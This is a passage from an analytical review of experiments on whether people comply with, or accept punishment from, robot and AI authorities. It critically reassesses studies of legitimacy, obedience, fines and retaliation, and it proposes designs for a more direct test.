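Cao and colleagues found that people complied more with a robot whose power was legitimate than with one whose power was illegitimate. This is the most direct support for the last step of the hypothesis, because they varied legitimacy instead of only asking people about it.

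The competence version has a weakness, though. A competent leader is more likely to be right, so a person who only wants a good result should follow it more closely, whatever she thinks of its right to lead. If her estimate and the leader's are both unbiased and their errors are independent, statistics shows how far she should move towards the leader's:

share of the way = (her error)² / ((her error)² + (leader's error)²)

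Suppose she is typically off by 20 tokens. She should move 20 per cent of the way towards the leader's answer if the leader is typically off by 40, but 80 per cent if it is typically off by only 10. Her compliance would be four times as high in the second case, though she might still think a robot shouldn't be in charge.

Procedural fairness is a cleaner test, because getting a position fairly doesn't improve a leader's estimates. But participants may have assumed that a fair process picks better leaders. They may also have expected a leader who got the position fairly to be fair with the bonuses, which would give them a selfish reason to comply.

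In the third experiment, Cao and colleagues simulated a more realistic collaboration with either a robot or a human leader. They measured how legitimate people thought the leader was instead of trying to change it. People saw the robot leader as less legitimate and complied with it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the difference in compliance.

This is a mediation result, so a general dislike of robots could explain both the low legitimacy and the low compliance. The other two experiments reduce this concern, since they show that giving people grounds to accept a robot's power can change what they do. Together, the three experiments suggest that robots start with low perceived legitimacy and that this somewhat reduces compliance.

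It is harder to judge how much compliance a robot or AI could gain from being seen as legitimate. Cao and colleagues call their manipulation of legitimacy relatively weak, so months of sound decisions might have a larger effect. But in a workplace or on a street, rules and the threat of penalties also affect compliance, so legitimacy could matter less there.

Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?*, propose that both legitimacy and social presence, the sense of dealing with someone real, help explain compliance with AI leaders. Social presence matters because people behave differently when they think someone is forming an opinion of them.

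### The fear of being judged

*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors are less likely to be followed* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments in which people complied less with moral advice at work when it came from a machine. The paper does not use legitimacy to explain this result. It had 1,642 participants, including 179 in pilot studies. Participants imagined working for a company that was collecting donations or recruiting volunteers, and first said how much they would give. They then read that their supervisor was either a human manager or an algorithm, saw an organisational chart with the supervisor above them, received the supervisor's recommendation, and gave a final answer.

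Xu and colleagues measured compliance as the share of the distance that people moved towards the recommendation:

compliance = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

For example, if someone plans to volunteer for 100 hours a year, hears a recommendation of 416 and settles on 258, her compliance is 158/316, or 0.5. These were the averages:

| Request | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
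|---|---|---|
| Environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walking for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Donation to a team member in difficulty | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Disaster relief, with the donation on the employee's record | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Donation for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Volunteering at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The human scored higher in all six experiments, but the measure is noisy. Someone who first offers 5,500 yuan, hears a recommendation of 5,600 and then gives 6,000 gets a score of 5, although she raised her offer by only 500 yuan. In the first experiment the gap was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and knowledge of AI. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single experiment.

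Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to *evaluation apprehension*, or worry about what someone will think of you. They asked participants, for instance, whether the supervisor would look down on them if they performed poorly. People worried less about this with an algorithm. But in the experiment about the team member, this worry explained only about 0.04 of the 0.35 gap in compliance. In the experiment about the sick child, they report that it explained the whole gap, although the direct and indirect effects they give add up to only about half the difference between the averages.

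The disaster relief experiment gives better evidence because Xu and colleagues varied the worry directly. They told some participants that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including this donation, and write a personal report. They told others that the supervisor would evaluate only their job performance, not the donation. Average compliance was 0.61 when the donation counted and 0.26 when it didn't. The human supervisor's advantage was significant only when the donation counted.

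Tyler's theory says that people who accept an authority have a reason to comply even when nobody is checking. Here, compliance fell by more than half when the donation went unrecorded, which fits the hypothesis poorly. Embarrassment may not fully explain the drop, since an employee could also expect a bad report to harm her pay or career. In that case, the result looks like ordinary deterrence.

The experiments don't rule out legitimacy as a cause of compliance. Xu and colleagues didn't measure it, and they suggest that people followed the human supervisors so closely because they hold legitimate authority. Legitimacy might therefore have raised compliance with both supervisors, while worry about being judged widened the gap between them. The participants also received advice about generosity, not orders, and they gave away imaginary money. A person might accept that her boss has the right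 to set her working hours but not to tell her how much to donate.

### Obeying a robot with no record

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter urge people to give someone what they thought were electric shocks, and many obeyed. Robotics researchers have used a similar procedure with boring tasks instead of shocks.

In the best-known version, Cormier and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand. Half worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and half under Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. According to the researchers' article *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), when people tried to quit, the experimenter first said "Please continue. We need more data" and became more insistent, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot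 Boss* reports that the session ended after 80 minutes or once a person had objected five times.

The Billfold's *Welcome, Robot Bosses* (2014) reports that 46 per cent of people obeyed the robot, compared with 86 per cent for the human. The researchers had expected people to essentially ignore the robot. SWPS University in Poland reports a smaller gap in its own research, with 63 per cent obeying a humanoid robot and 75 per cent a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, a difference that obedience rates alone don't measure.

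Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long people kept practising a task when told to continue. Participants looked for military vehicles in blurry radar images, and a coach announced how many they had found. They could ask to move on to a test at any time. The first four times they asked, the coach told them to keep practising, and the fifth time, the practice ended. The screen showed made-up scores just above the pass mark, so participants had reason to think the coach was wrong.

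The first study had 60 civilians, and the second had 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy. The coach was a human, a Nao, or a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a new shell. Some cadets instead had Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The table shows how many minutes, on average, people kept practising after they first asked to stop.

| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
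| Nao | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Modified vacuum cleaner | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter | – | 7.8 |

People complied with the human for at least twice as long as with any robot, and compliance times did not differ significantly between the robots. People were as accurate for the robots as for the human, so they were making an effort for both. However, nobody practised without a coach. A message on the screen might also have kept people going for ten minutes, so these times don't show how much authority the robots had.

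Military training made no obvious difference to how long people complied with the robots. Cadets complied for an average of 9.3 minutes and civilians for 9.7. Cadets complied with the human for longer than civilians did, although Haring and colleagues didn't test this difference. The cadets' human coach was in her fourth year, while most of the Academy's volunteers are in their first, so many of the cadets were probably obeying a senior. The robots had no rank, and being put in charge of the practice by the experimenter doesn't seem to have given them the standing of a senior cadet.

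Several participants complained that the coach's feedback didn't help them learn. Haring and colleagues suggest that this weakened the robots' authority by making them seem less expert. That would fit Kim and Phillips's idea that a robot's standing depends on evidence of competence. But the human coaches gave the same scripted feedback, so the people who obeyed them must either have excused it in a human or had some other reason to obey, such as not wanting to be rude.

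### Height, names and other cues

People may comply with a robot because of features that have nothing to do with its decisions. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested this with a service table on wheels. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left each alone to wait for course credits. The table then rolled in with a tablet that invited the student to answer 300 questions, with a chance to stop after every 25. The table was 95 centimetres tall for half of the students and 132 centimetres tall for the other half.

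Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short table and 80.6 for the tall one, although people tend to comply more with tall humans. The students rated the two tables about equally competent but felt less comfortable with the tall one, and some called the short one cute. The difference in questions answered only just reached statistical significance, with 22 students in each group, so the true effect could be much smaller. The tables only made requests, and a cute robot might do worse if it had to give an order.

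Faber and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with telepresence robots, which let a person speak to others through a screen on wheels. The speaker had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. People may therefore have treated the robot's height as the speaker's own, while they treated the table as an object that could be in their way.

A name and a friendlier introduction may also increase compliance. In the last of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the AI supervisor in the table above was called "Algorithm CyBer" and described in the third person. Another group's AI supervisor introduced itself with "Hi! I'm Archie." Both AI supervisors held the same position and made the same recommendation, but compliance was 0.62 for Archie and 0.42 for CyBer, compared with 0.72 for the human supervisor.

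These cues don't work reliably. The school security paper cites a robot guard that people obeyed more often when they thought it was more humanlike, but also several studies in which making a robot more humanlike had no significant effect. It also cites a finding that a robot's credibility didn't affect compliance. If that held generally, people might not comply more with a robot that judged well.

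In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues aim to use cues to make a robot seem to have abilities worthy of respect, so that people comply more without attributing its authority to a person or organisation behind it. In the terms of the previous section, the robot would have neither borrowed nor earned legitimacy. A city that gave its robots a deeper voice and a sterner posture could see compliance rise even though the robots' judgement had not improved.

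Changes in a robot's appearance also complicate studies of compliance over time. Suppose a city replaces its traffic robots with a new model after six months and riders become more obedient. They may now think the robots are fairer, or they may respond better to the new model's appearance.

### Whether compliance requires legitimacy

In the file-renaming experiment, 46 per cent of people obeyed the small robot even though it had no track record, so people can comply with a machine that has not earned any legitimacy. The robot may have gained some legitimacy from the institution behind the study, since participants had agreed to take part in scientific research and may have thought that whoever or whatever ran the session was entitled to give instructions. But the man in the lab coat had the same institution behind him and got almost twice as much obedience, so the institution's legitimacy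 can't explain everything unless it transfers more easily to a human than to a robot.

Legitimacy doesn't guarantee compliance either. In Alam and Rai's experiments, a good reputation made the police seem more legitimate but didn't make people significantly more willing to comply. In Xu and colleagues' study, compliance fell when donations went unrecorded, which is another example if they are right that the supervisors held legitimate authority.

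The experiments by Cao and colleagues support the claim that perceived legitimacy makes people more likely to comply, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. People may obey an authority they consider illegitimate or disobey one they consider legitimate.

These experiments do not fully test Kim and Phillips's hypothesis, because none of them built up a machine's legitimacy through a long record of decisions. Cao and colleagues gave people reasons to think the robot's power was legitimate or illegitimate. Saunderson and Nejat gave Pepper a role, and Xu and colleagues put an algorithm on an organisational chart. Haring and colleagues' robots spent less than an hour with each person, and Faber and colleagues' table made a single request.

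Reading that a robot is competent could affect people quite differently from seeing it make 200 sound decisions. People can forget or doubt a written description, while the decisions are harder to dismiss. But seeing that many decisions would also make people familiar with the robot, habituate them to it and give them a better sense of their chance of getting caught.

An experiment could separate legitimacy from some of these other influences by having two groups each work under a robot for 50 rounds. The robot would divide bonuses fairly in one group and favour some workers in the other, but its advice would be equally good in both. Everyone would then do a new task in which the robot has no control over money, nobody records who follows it, and complying takes a little effort. Both groups would be equally used to the robot and have the same reason to trust its advice. If the fairly treated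 group complied more, legitimacy would be a good explanation, though gratitude would be another.

Even that experiment would test only whether people follow instructions, not whether they accept punishment. The leaders, coaches and supervisors in these studies didn't punish anyone for breaking a rule, unlike the exoskeleton in the next section.

### When the robot is wrong

*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) shows why more compliance, which has counted as success so far, may not be a good thing. Participants cooked two recipes on a pretend stove while a robot arm passed them the ingredients. For some, the arm was a supervisor that gave step-by-step instructions. For others, it was a subordinate that said it was still learning and waited for them to ask for each item. Once in each recipe, it handed over the wrong ingredient, either a mushroom instead of sausage or a zucchini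 instead of spinach.

People used the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of 35 with the subordinate robot. In four of the nine, they hadn't noticed the mistake. In the other five, they pointed it out aloud (one asked "what if it is wrong") but used the ingredient anyway. Although people complied more with the supervisor, they didn't trust it significantly more after the first recipe (63 out of 100, compared with 58 for the subordinate).

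The comparison exaggerates the effect of authority somewhat. People who had just asked the subordinate robot for sausage could easily spot a mushroom, and that robot had warned them that it needed supervision. As Karli and colleagues acknowledge, people may also have taken the supervisor for an expert. The researchers excluded five participants who hadn't seen the supervisor robot as an authority. If none of these five used the wrong ingredient in either recipe, including them would lower the rate from 30 to about 23 per cent. People also had little reason to object, because the stove was pretend and nobody was going to eat the food.

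Still, the five who spotted the mistake and carried on illustrate a problem with legitimacy. Seeing an authority as legitimate partly means accepting its decisions even when you disagree with them, which helps when the authority is right but does harm when it is wrong.

Suppose a traffic robot gives 1,000 orders, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, such as an order to reverse into the path of a turning bus. The made-up numbers below compare wary riders with riders who fully accept the robot's authority.

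| | Wary riders | Accepting riders |
|---|---|---|
| Right orders obeyed | 855 (90%) | 931 (98%) |
| Wrong orders obeyed | 10 (20%) | 49 (98%) |
| All orders obeyed | 865 (86.5%) | 980 (98%) |

The accepting riders obey 76 more right orders than the wary riders, but also 39 more wrong ones. The city is better off with the wary riders if the harm from obeying a wrong order is more than about twice the benefit of obeying a right one. A survey that recorded only overall compliance would make the accepting riders look better. Researchers should therefore include some wrong orders, as Karli and colleagues did, and report compliance with them separately.

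Researchers should also check whether people can still tell good decisions from bad ones after a long run of good ones. If the hypothesis is right, people should comply most with a robot that has been right for months, so they would be least likely to resist its next mistake.

Karli and colleagues found one possible remedy, which was for the robot to admit its mistake. During the second recipe, it said "Oops. I think I made a mistake" three seconds after its error. Eight of the nine cases of people using the wrong ingredient came from the first recipe, when the robot had not acknowledged its error. However, everyone did the recipes in the same order, so people may have been more alert during the second because they had already seen the robot make a mistake.

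The robot could admit its errors on cue because the researchers had programmed it to make them. Outside the laboratory, a robot would have to detect its own mistakes quickly. A traffic robot that could tell a rider was behind the line wouldn't order him to reverse, so only the rider will be able to catch many of its mistakes.

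## Laboratory experiments in which machines punish people

Few experiments have studied whether people accept punishment from a machine. In some, a real machine punished the participants, and in another the participants only believed they were dealing with machines.

### Ten seconds in a locked exoskeleton

In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) built a plywood exoskeleton that rests on the wearer's shoulders and can lock both arms in place. Forty people wore it while sorting coloured chips into five containers. Each container's label named one colour in letters of another. On-screen instructions switched without warning between sorting by the word and sorting by the colour of its letters.

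A participant who put a chip in the wrong container, or took more than about three seconds per chip, heard a voice say "Stop now! You are being punished" and give the reason, and then had to stop for ten seconds. Everyone did two two-minute rounds. In one round, the voice was the only punishment, and in the other, the exoskeleton also locked the participant's arms. People could ignore the voice or try to work around the lock.

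The robot punished 20 of the participants by itself. The experimenter punished the other 20 with a recording of the experimenter's own voice and a button that locked the same exoskeleton, but could do so only when the software had detected an error. Because the software detected the errors in both groups, the experiment compares who seemed to deliver the punishment, not who decided on it.

Participants complied with every punishment in 30 of the 40 rounds with the human punisher and in 21 of the 40 with the robot. Jois and Wagner report a p-value of 0.036, so a gap at least this large would occur less than 4 per cent of the time if the punisher made no difference. They suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

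The evidence is weaker than this p-value implies. The test treats the 80 rounds as independent, but each person did two of them, and someone who defies a punisher once is likely to do it again. Of the 40 people, 21 complied fully in both rounds, 10 in neither and only 9 in one. If each person is scored 0, 1 or 2 for the number of rounds in which they complied fully, comparing the two groups of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.09. Jois and Wagner also hadn't planned to analyse compliance, because they didn't expect people to defy the punishments. Unplanned analyses are more likely to produce a low p-value by chance.

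The experiment also gave people a financial reason to disobey. Anyone who sorted 40 chips in a 120-second round earned a $3 bonus. Stopping for four punishments would leave only 80 seconds for sorting, cutting the time available per chip from three seconds to two. Some participants said afterwards that they had carried on sorting for the money. Both groups had the same bonus, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the overall level of compliance a poor guide to how people would treat a robot when they have nothing to gain by defying it.

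The robot's group also made more mistakes, by 2.28 per round when the voice was the only punishment and by 1.67 when the exoskeleton locked. More mistakes meant more punishments, and ignoring just one meant that the round no longer counted as fully compliant. Suppose that everyone has a 0.9 probability of obeying each punishment. If one group complies fully in 75 per cent of rounds, a group that receives two more punishments per round will do so in only 61 per cent (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if it respects its punisher just as much. The actual figure for the robot's group was 52.5 per cent, so the extra punishments could account for more than half of the gap. Disobedience could also have caused mistakes, since Jois and Wagner suspect that people who kept sorting during a punishment made more of them as a result.

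The sensors misread about one chip in 40, so a person who sorted 40 chips could expect roughly one punishment for a mistake she hadn't made. If she also made four real mistakes, a fifth of her punishments would be wrongful. Under the Beta model, with the weights used earlier for the sceptical onlooker, her estimate of the machine's competence would eventually settle at only 0.44. Wrongful punishments occurred in both groups, though people might forgive them less readily in a robot.

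Jois and Wagner measured whether people accept a machine's sanction, the last step in Kim and Phillips's chain. Every punishment lasted ten seconds whatever the mistake, so proportionality didn't vary. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and safe the robot seemed, but not whether it was fair or had any right to punish them. Jois and Wagner compared the rounds by type of punishment, not by order, so their results don't show whether compliance changed as people gained experience.

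Some participants' comments suggest that they didn't consider the voice a punishment. One said "it felt more correct to stop after a physical restraint", and took the voice for a warning. If that comment is typical, people may not consider themselves punished by a robot that can only speak, like those in Hangzhou. People complied fully in 28 of the 40 rounds with the lock and 23 of the 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

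A stern manner might increase compliance. Jois and Wagner describe an earlier field experiment in which a humanoid robot asked pedestrians to stop using their phones while walking. More complied when the robot approached like a security guard about to reprimand someone than when it approached in a friendly way. But the experiment varied only the robot's manner, not how well it judged.

### Twenty rounds of fines

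In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) ran an experiment that looks much more like the long series of proportionate punishments that Kim and Phillips, whose paper they cite, had in mind. In each of the 20 rounds of a public goods game, four players received 200 points each and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each point contributed returned half a point to every player, so the group received two points in total but the contributor got back only half a point.

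The rule was to contribute all 200 points. Anyone who contributed less had to pay a fine and chose whether a computer or a fifth participant, called the external observer, would impose it. The groups changed every round. The analysis of violations covers 1,761 decisions, about as many as 88 contributors would make in 20 rounds.

There were three versions of the game:

- In the first, a table fixed the fine for every contribution, so the computer and the observer would impose the same amount.
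- In the second, there were two tables, one harsher than the other. The computer picked between them at random, while the observer was free to choose.
- In the third, players knew only that they would lose "some points".

Locci and Massoni found that people who had broken the rule by a large amount preferred the computer when they were uncertain how severe the penalty would be. This need not show any respect for the computer. In the second version, someone who kept 100 points would pay 95 under the mild table and 150 under the harsh one, so the computer's average fine was 122.5. If *q* is the probability that the observer picks the mild table, the observer's average fine is:

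150 − 55 × *q*

This is lower than the computer's only if *q* is more than one half. A player who had kept half her points and expected the observer to be indignant should therefore have chosen the computer, even if she thought a computer had no right to fine anyone.

Players rated fines from the human observer and the computer about equally fair, with one exception. They thought a mild fine from the observer was fairer than the same fine from the computer when the observer could have been harsh but chose the mild table. The observer had chosen to be lenient, whereas the computer's choice was effectively random. People may likewise give a robot that always calculates the proportionate fine little credit for leniency, because it didn't choose to be lenient.

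These ratings can't show what effect the punisher's identity had, because the players chose their own punishers. Someone who trusts people more than computers would tend to choose the observer and might rate the observer's fines more generously. When the penalty was uncertain, people who broke the rule by more tended to choose the computer, and they also had larger fines to judge. Locci and Massoni could have reduced this problem by asking players for their choice, following it in most cases, and assigning the punisher at random in the rest. Comparing only the randomly assigned cases would show the effect of the punisher.

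### Why the violations fell

The probability that a player broke the rule fell by about 1.3 percentage points per round, or roughly 25 points between the first round and the last. Average contributions rose by a little over one point per round, whereas they fell over time in the public goods game that Mutzner and colleagues ran without fines. These trends do not by themselves show that repeated proportionate punishment made people more willing to comply.

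The fines could explain this more simply. A player who keeps 100 points instead of putting them into the project loses 50 in income from it, so she gains 50 overall. The table compares this gain with the fines in the examples Locci and Massoni gave their players.

| Points kept | Gain before the fine | Mild fine | Result | Harsh fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 60 | −55 |
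| 50 | 25 | 45 | −20 | 100 | −75 |
| 100 | 50 | 95 | −45 | 150 | −100 |
| 200 | 100 | 195 | −95 | 250 | −150 |

Even under the mild table, a player who keeps ten points only breaks even, and keeping more loses money. So a player could learn to contribute without caring about the computer's fairness or authority.

Learning this from experience could take a while, because under the mild table a player can lose points by breaking the rule and still finish ahead of those who followed it. Suppose the other three players contribute 200 points each and Ana contributes 100. The project pays everyone 350 points. Ana also has the 100 points she kept, minus a fine of 95, so she ends the round with 355, five more than the others. If she had contributed everything, she would have had 400. Cheating seems profitable if she compares herself with the other players, and she has to compare her own results over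 several rounds, or do the sums, to see that it isn't. Her income also depends on the other players, who change every round, which makes the comparison harder. If people are learning under these conditions, violations should fall gradually.

Under the mild table, though, someone who cares only about money should be indifferent between contributing 190 points and 200. If players who had been keeping ten points gradually gave them up in this version of the game, something other than the fines, such as respect for the rule, would have to explain it. The overall fall in violations doesn't show whether this happened. It also doesn't show that people became more obedient towards the computer in particular, because it combines all three versions and both kinds of punisher.

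After allowing for differences between the players, Locci and Massoni found that people broke the rule about 18 percentage points less often when they knew nothing about the size of the fines than when they knew both possible tables of fines. Before being fined, the players who knew nothing had the least evidence about whether the punishments would be proportionate, so fear of the unknown is a more likely reason for their obedience than a belief that the fines were fair. The average contribution didn't differ significantly between the versions of the experiment, so the effect of uncertainty was clearer on whether people broke the rule than on how much they gave.

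Results from one game may not carry over to another, even when all the players are human. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game, including its length and whether players could see each other's earnings. They tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people and concluded that researchers should ask under what conditions punishment works, rather than whether it works. Locci and Massoni tested three combinations, all with the same length and rate of return.

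### Partners that people take for machines

In *Judged by Robots*, the punisher had authority over the players, whereas in most public goods experiments with punishment, the players punish each other. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, used a game of this kind to study the *machine penalty*, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with humans.

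Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and the researchers falsely told some groups that each player's three partners were machines. Because every partner was actually human, any difference between the groups had to start with what people believed. Some groups saw only the total contribution. Others saw what each player gave, and some of these could also pay to reward or punish one another. The table shows how much less people contributed when told their partners were machines.

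| What players could do | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Punishment on its own raised contributions by about the same amount whether people were grouped with a human or a supposed machine, so they still cooperated less with the supposed machine (the "machine penalty"). Makovi and colleagues attribute the rise to people's fear of being punished.

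The machine penalty disappeared only when players could both reward and punish. The researchers' exploratory explanation is that people who got rewards from supposed machines tended to lower their next contribution, as if to find out how little they could give and still be rewarded. They stopped doing this once their partners could also punish them, which looks more like caution than a new respect for machines.

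Players hardly ever punished each other. With human partners and no rewards, each group used about 2 per cent of its 240 opportunities, or around five punishments in the whole game and little more than one per player. With supposed machine partners, the rate was about 4 per cent. So few cases can't have given players much evidence that their partners punished fairly, and the possibility of punishment seems to have been enough.

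Machines can also punish by withdrawing cooperation. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a pre-programmed partner, which the researchers presented as either a bot or a human. Some partners played tit for tat, a simple form of proportionate punishment in which a player copies the other's last move and so answers each betrayal with one betrayal. The odds that people cooperated were 2.5 times as high with this partner as with one that chose at random. Cooperation with the random partner dropped over time but stayed high with tit for tat.

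Learning from payoffs could explain this too, since cheating a tit-for-tat partner lowers a player's payoff in the next round. But in the same experiment, a partner that always cooperated, and so never punished anyone, raised the odds of cooperation almost as much, by a factor of 2.3. Learning from payoffs can't easily explain that, because cheating such a partner yields the highest payoff in the usual form of this game. People may have cooperated out of goodwill, which suggests that a machine could win cooperation without punishing.

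Unconditional generosity was less successful when people met a new partner each time. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants played ten rounds, knew whether each partner was a human or an AI agent, and exchanged messages before choosing. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperative. People may find it easier to exploit a generous partner they won't meet again. The result for fair agents is encouraging for Kim and Phillips because an openly labelled machine can overcome the penalty through its conduct. But these agents could also persuade people with their messages, and they had no authority to punish anyone.

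### Turning down the power on a robot boss

Makovi and colleagues note that punishment can backfire among humans, because people may see it as malicious and retaliate. They argue that this is less of a concern with machines, which don't seem to have emotions or intentions. In *When your boss is a robot*, Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) tested how people respond to a robot that does seem to have intentions.

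In the first experiment, 179 students at an Asian university each worked beside an actor posing as another student, while a robot supervised them. After a quiz on obscure football facts, the robot told the student, "Your score was significantly below average on this assessment. This is very bad." After a second task, it said that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had done so poorly on both and that the student was dragging the team down. It gave every student the same feedback, regardless of how well they had done. In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticise the actor instead.

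The researchers then gave each student a knob that diverted power away from the robot, with settings from 1 to 7. They told students that a setting of 7 would put the robot in a state "like a coma". Students whom the robot had criticised chose an average setting of 3.86, and onlookers chose 3.55. In both experiments, students who found the criticism more abusive tended to choose higher settings, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28. This is roughly the reverse of Kim and Phillips's chain, since people who thought a machine had treated someone badly were more willing to act against it.

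Yam and colleagues' main claim is about robots that seem human. Half of the students had a robot called Paul, with an animated face and an American accent, and the other half had "Robot 17,541", with a blank screen and a mechanical voice. The humanlike robot made students think robots more capable of thinking and planning. Students who thought this tended to find the criticism more abusive, and those who found it more abusive tended to retaliate more. But this path accounted for only 0.08 points on the seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.04 in the second. Overall, students turned the knob almost equally far for both robots, and the correlations between human likeness and retaliation were just 0.01 and 0.07. Either some other effect of the face and name cancelled out the extra retaliation, or the path reflects differences between students that the robot didn't cause.

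The knob is also an imperfect measure of spite. The researchers told the students that the robot used a lot of electricity, so some may have turned it down to save power or out of curiosity. The study also had no comparison group with a human supervisor, or with a robot that gave praise or deserved criticism, so there is no baseline for the averages of 3.86 and 3.55. We therefore can't tell how much retaliation a robot would have met if its criticism had been accurate.

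The two experiments suggest that onlookers find a robot's criticism more abusive than its targets do, a difference Kim and Phillips left open. Onlookers rated the robot's treatment of their partner 5.65 out of 7 for abusiveness, while the students it criticised rated their own treatment 4.84. Perhaps the targets partly believed they had done badly, since neither task let them judge their own performance. Because these were separate experiments, the groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, a city shouldn't assume that onlookers will side with the robot just because it isn't rebuking them.

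### Following a rule when nobody punishes

All of these experiments gave people a reason to fear or resent the machine. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people follow a machine's rule when they have no reason to do either. They showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant, who kept whatever was left, pressed a stop button.

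The researchers gave participants a rule, which was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Participants who broke it were not punished and harmed no one. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and others that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it.

Similar shares of people followed the rule when it came from ChatGPT (64.3 per cent) and when it came from a human (63.9 per cent). Suri and colleagues explain compliance using a framework with four kinds of reasons: respect for rules as such, incentives, social expectations, and concern for others. Here, the incentives favoured disobedience and nobody else's income was at stake, which leaves respect for rules and a wish to do what others do or approve of. People who believed that others would obey,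 or would disapprove of disobedience, were more likely to obey, and this pattern was similar for both sources.

This result is very different from the exoskeleton results, where people seemed to comply less with the robot. One possible reason is that people care more about who punishes them than about who writes the rules. Another is that the human in the coin experiment was an anonymous stranger with no more standing than ChatGPT, while Jois and Wagner's human was an experimenter sitting in the room. Participants in both groups may also really have been obeying the researchers, who had presented the rule to them.

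The result casts some doubt on Kim and Phillips's expectation that a robot would begin with less standing than a human, because ChatGPT did as well as the human despite having no record of punishing anyone in this experiment. Each participant did the task only once, though, so the experiment can't show whether fair decisions would have raised the 64 per cent figure or unfair ones lowered it.

### What a direct test would need

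The table shows how much of the chain each of the main experiments covered.

| Experiment | Source of the sanction | Length | Fairness measured | Legitimacy measured | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jois and Wagner | Exoskeleton or human | 2 rounds | No | No | Stopping when punished |
| Locci and Massoni | Computer or human | 20 rounds | Yes | No | Contributing in full |
| Makovi and colleagues | Fellow players, some described as machines | 20 rounds | No | No | Amount contributed |
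| Yam and colleagues | Robot supervisor | 2 rebukes | Perceived abuse | No | Cutting the robot's power |
| Suri and colleagues | None | 1 decision | No | No | Following a costly rule |

None of these experiments measured legitimacy. A brief search found no experiment since 2021 that tests whether repeated, proportionate sanctions affect perceived legitimacy and, through it, compliance, though the search may have missed one.

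*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* mentions a finding that people complied more with a robot when its tone matched the seriousness of the task. This resembles proportionality, although it concerns the robot's manner rather than the size of a sanction. Claure and Narcomey (2026) criticise earlier research for measuring a robot's fairness only at the end of an interaction, and report two studies that track how people's judgements change during it. Their Space Invaders robot gives help, but researchers could use the same approach with a robot that issues fines.

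The hard part is to vary proportionality without also changing how much it pays to obey. Suppose that in each round of a game, chance gives a player the opportunity to commit either a minor violation, which costs the other players 10 points, or a serious one, which costs them 100. Either would earn her 20 points. A proportionate machine fines her 25 points for the minor violation and 75 for the serious one. A second machine does the opposite:

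| | Minor violation | Serious violation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the player, proportionate machine | −5 | −55 | −30 |
| Result for the player, disproportionate machine | −55 | −5 | −30 |

If the two kinds of opportunity are equally common, both machines make cheating equally unprofitable on average, and both catch every violation. The only difference is that the second punishes the wrong violations harshly. After 20 rounds, the researchers would ask players how fair and competent their machine was and whether it should keep its role. Then everyone would do the coin task under a rule the same machine had set, with no fines for breaking it.

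Players who had learned only that cheating is unprofitable would have no reason to wait for the plus sign, whichever machine they had played with. If more players waited in the group with the proportionate machine, and that group also rated its machine as more legitimate, the result would be the first real support for Kim and Phillips. If the two groups waited equally often, a long record of fair punishment would have produced no obedience beyond what the fines had already produced.

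## Automated penalties and rulings outside the laboratory

Unlike the laboratory experiments, speed cameras impose real penalties on a great many people and provide years of records of what those people did next. Some of the best records come from Říčany, a town of 16,000 just outside Prague that installed cameras on five commuter roads in 2014. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used these records to follow 1.3 million cars through 26 million trips.

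The cameras record each car's number plate as it enters and leaves a zone several hundred metres long, and the system calculates the car's average speed. A police officer checks the violations, and the town hall posts a ticket to the car's owner, so any legitimacy the cameras have probably comes from the town. Because the cameras record every car, Dušek and Traxler could also see the trips on which drivers kept to the limit, whereas most studies of punishment cover only offenders who are caught again.

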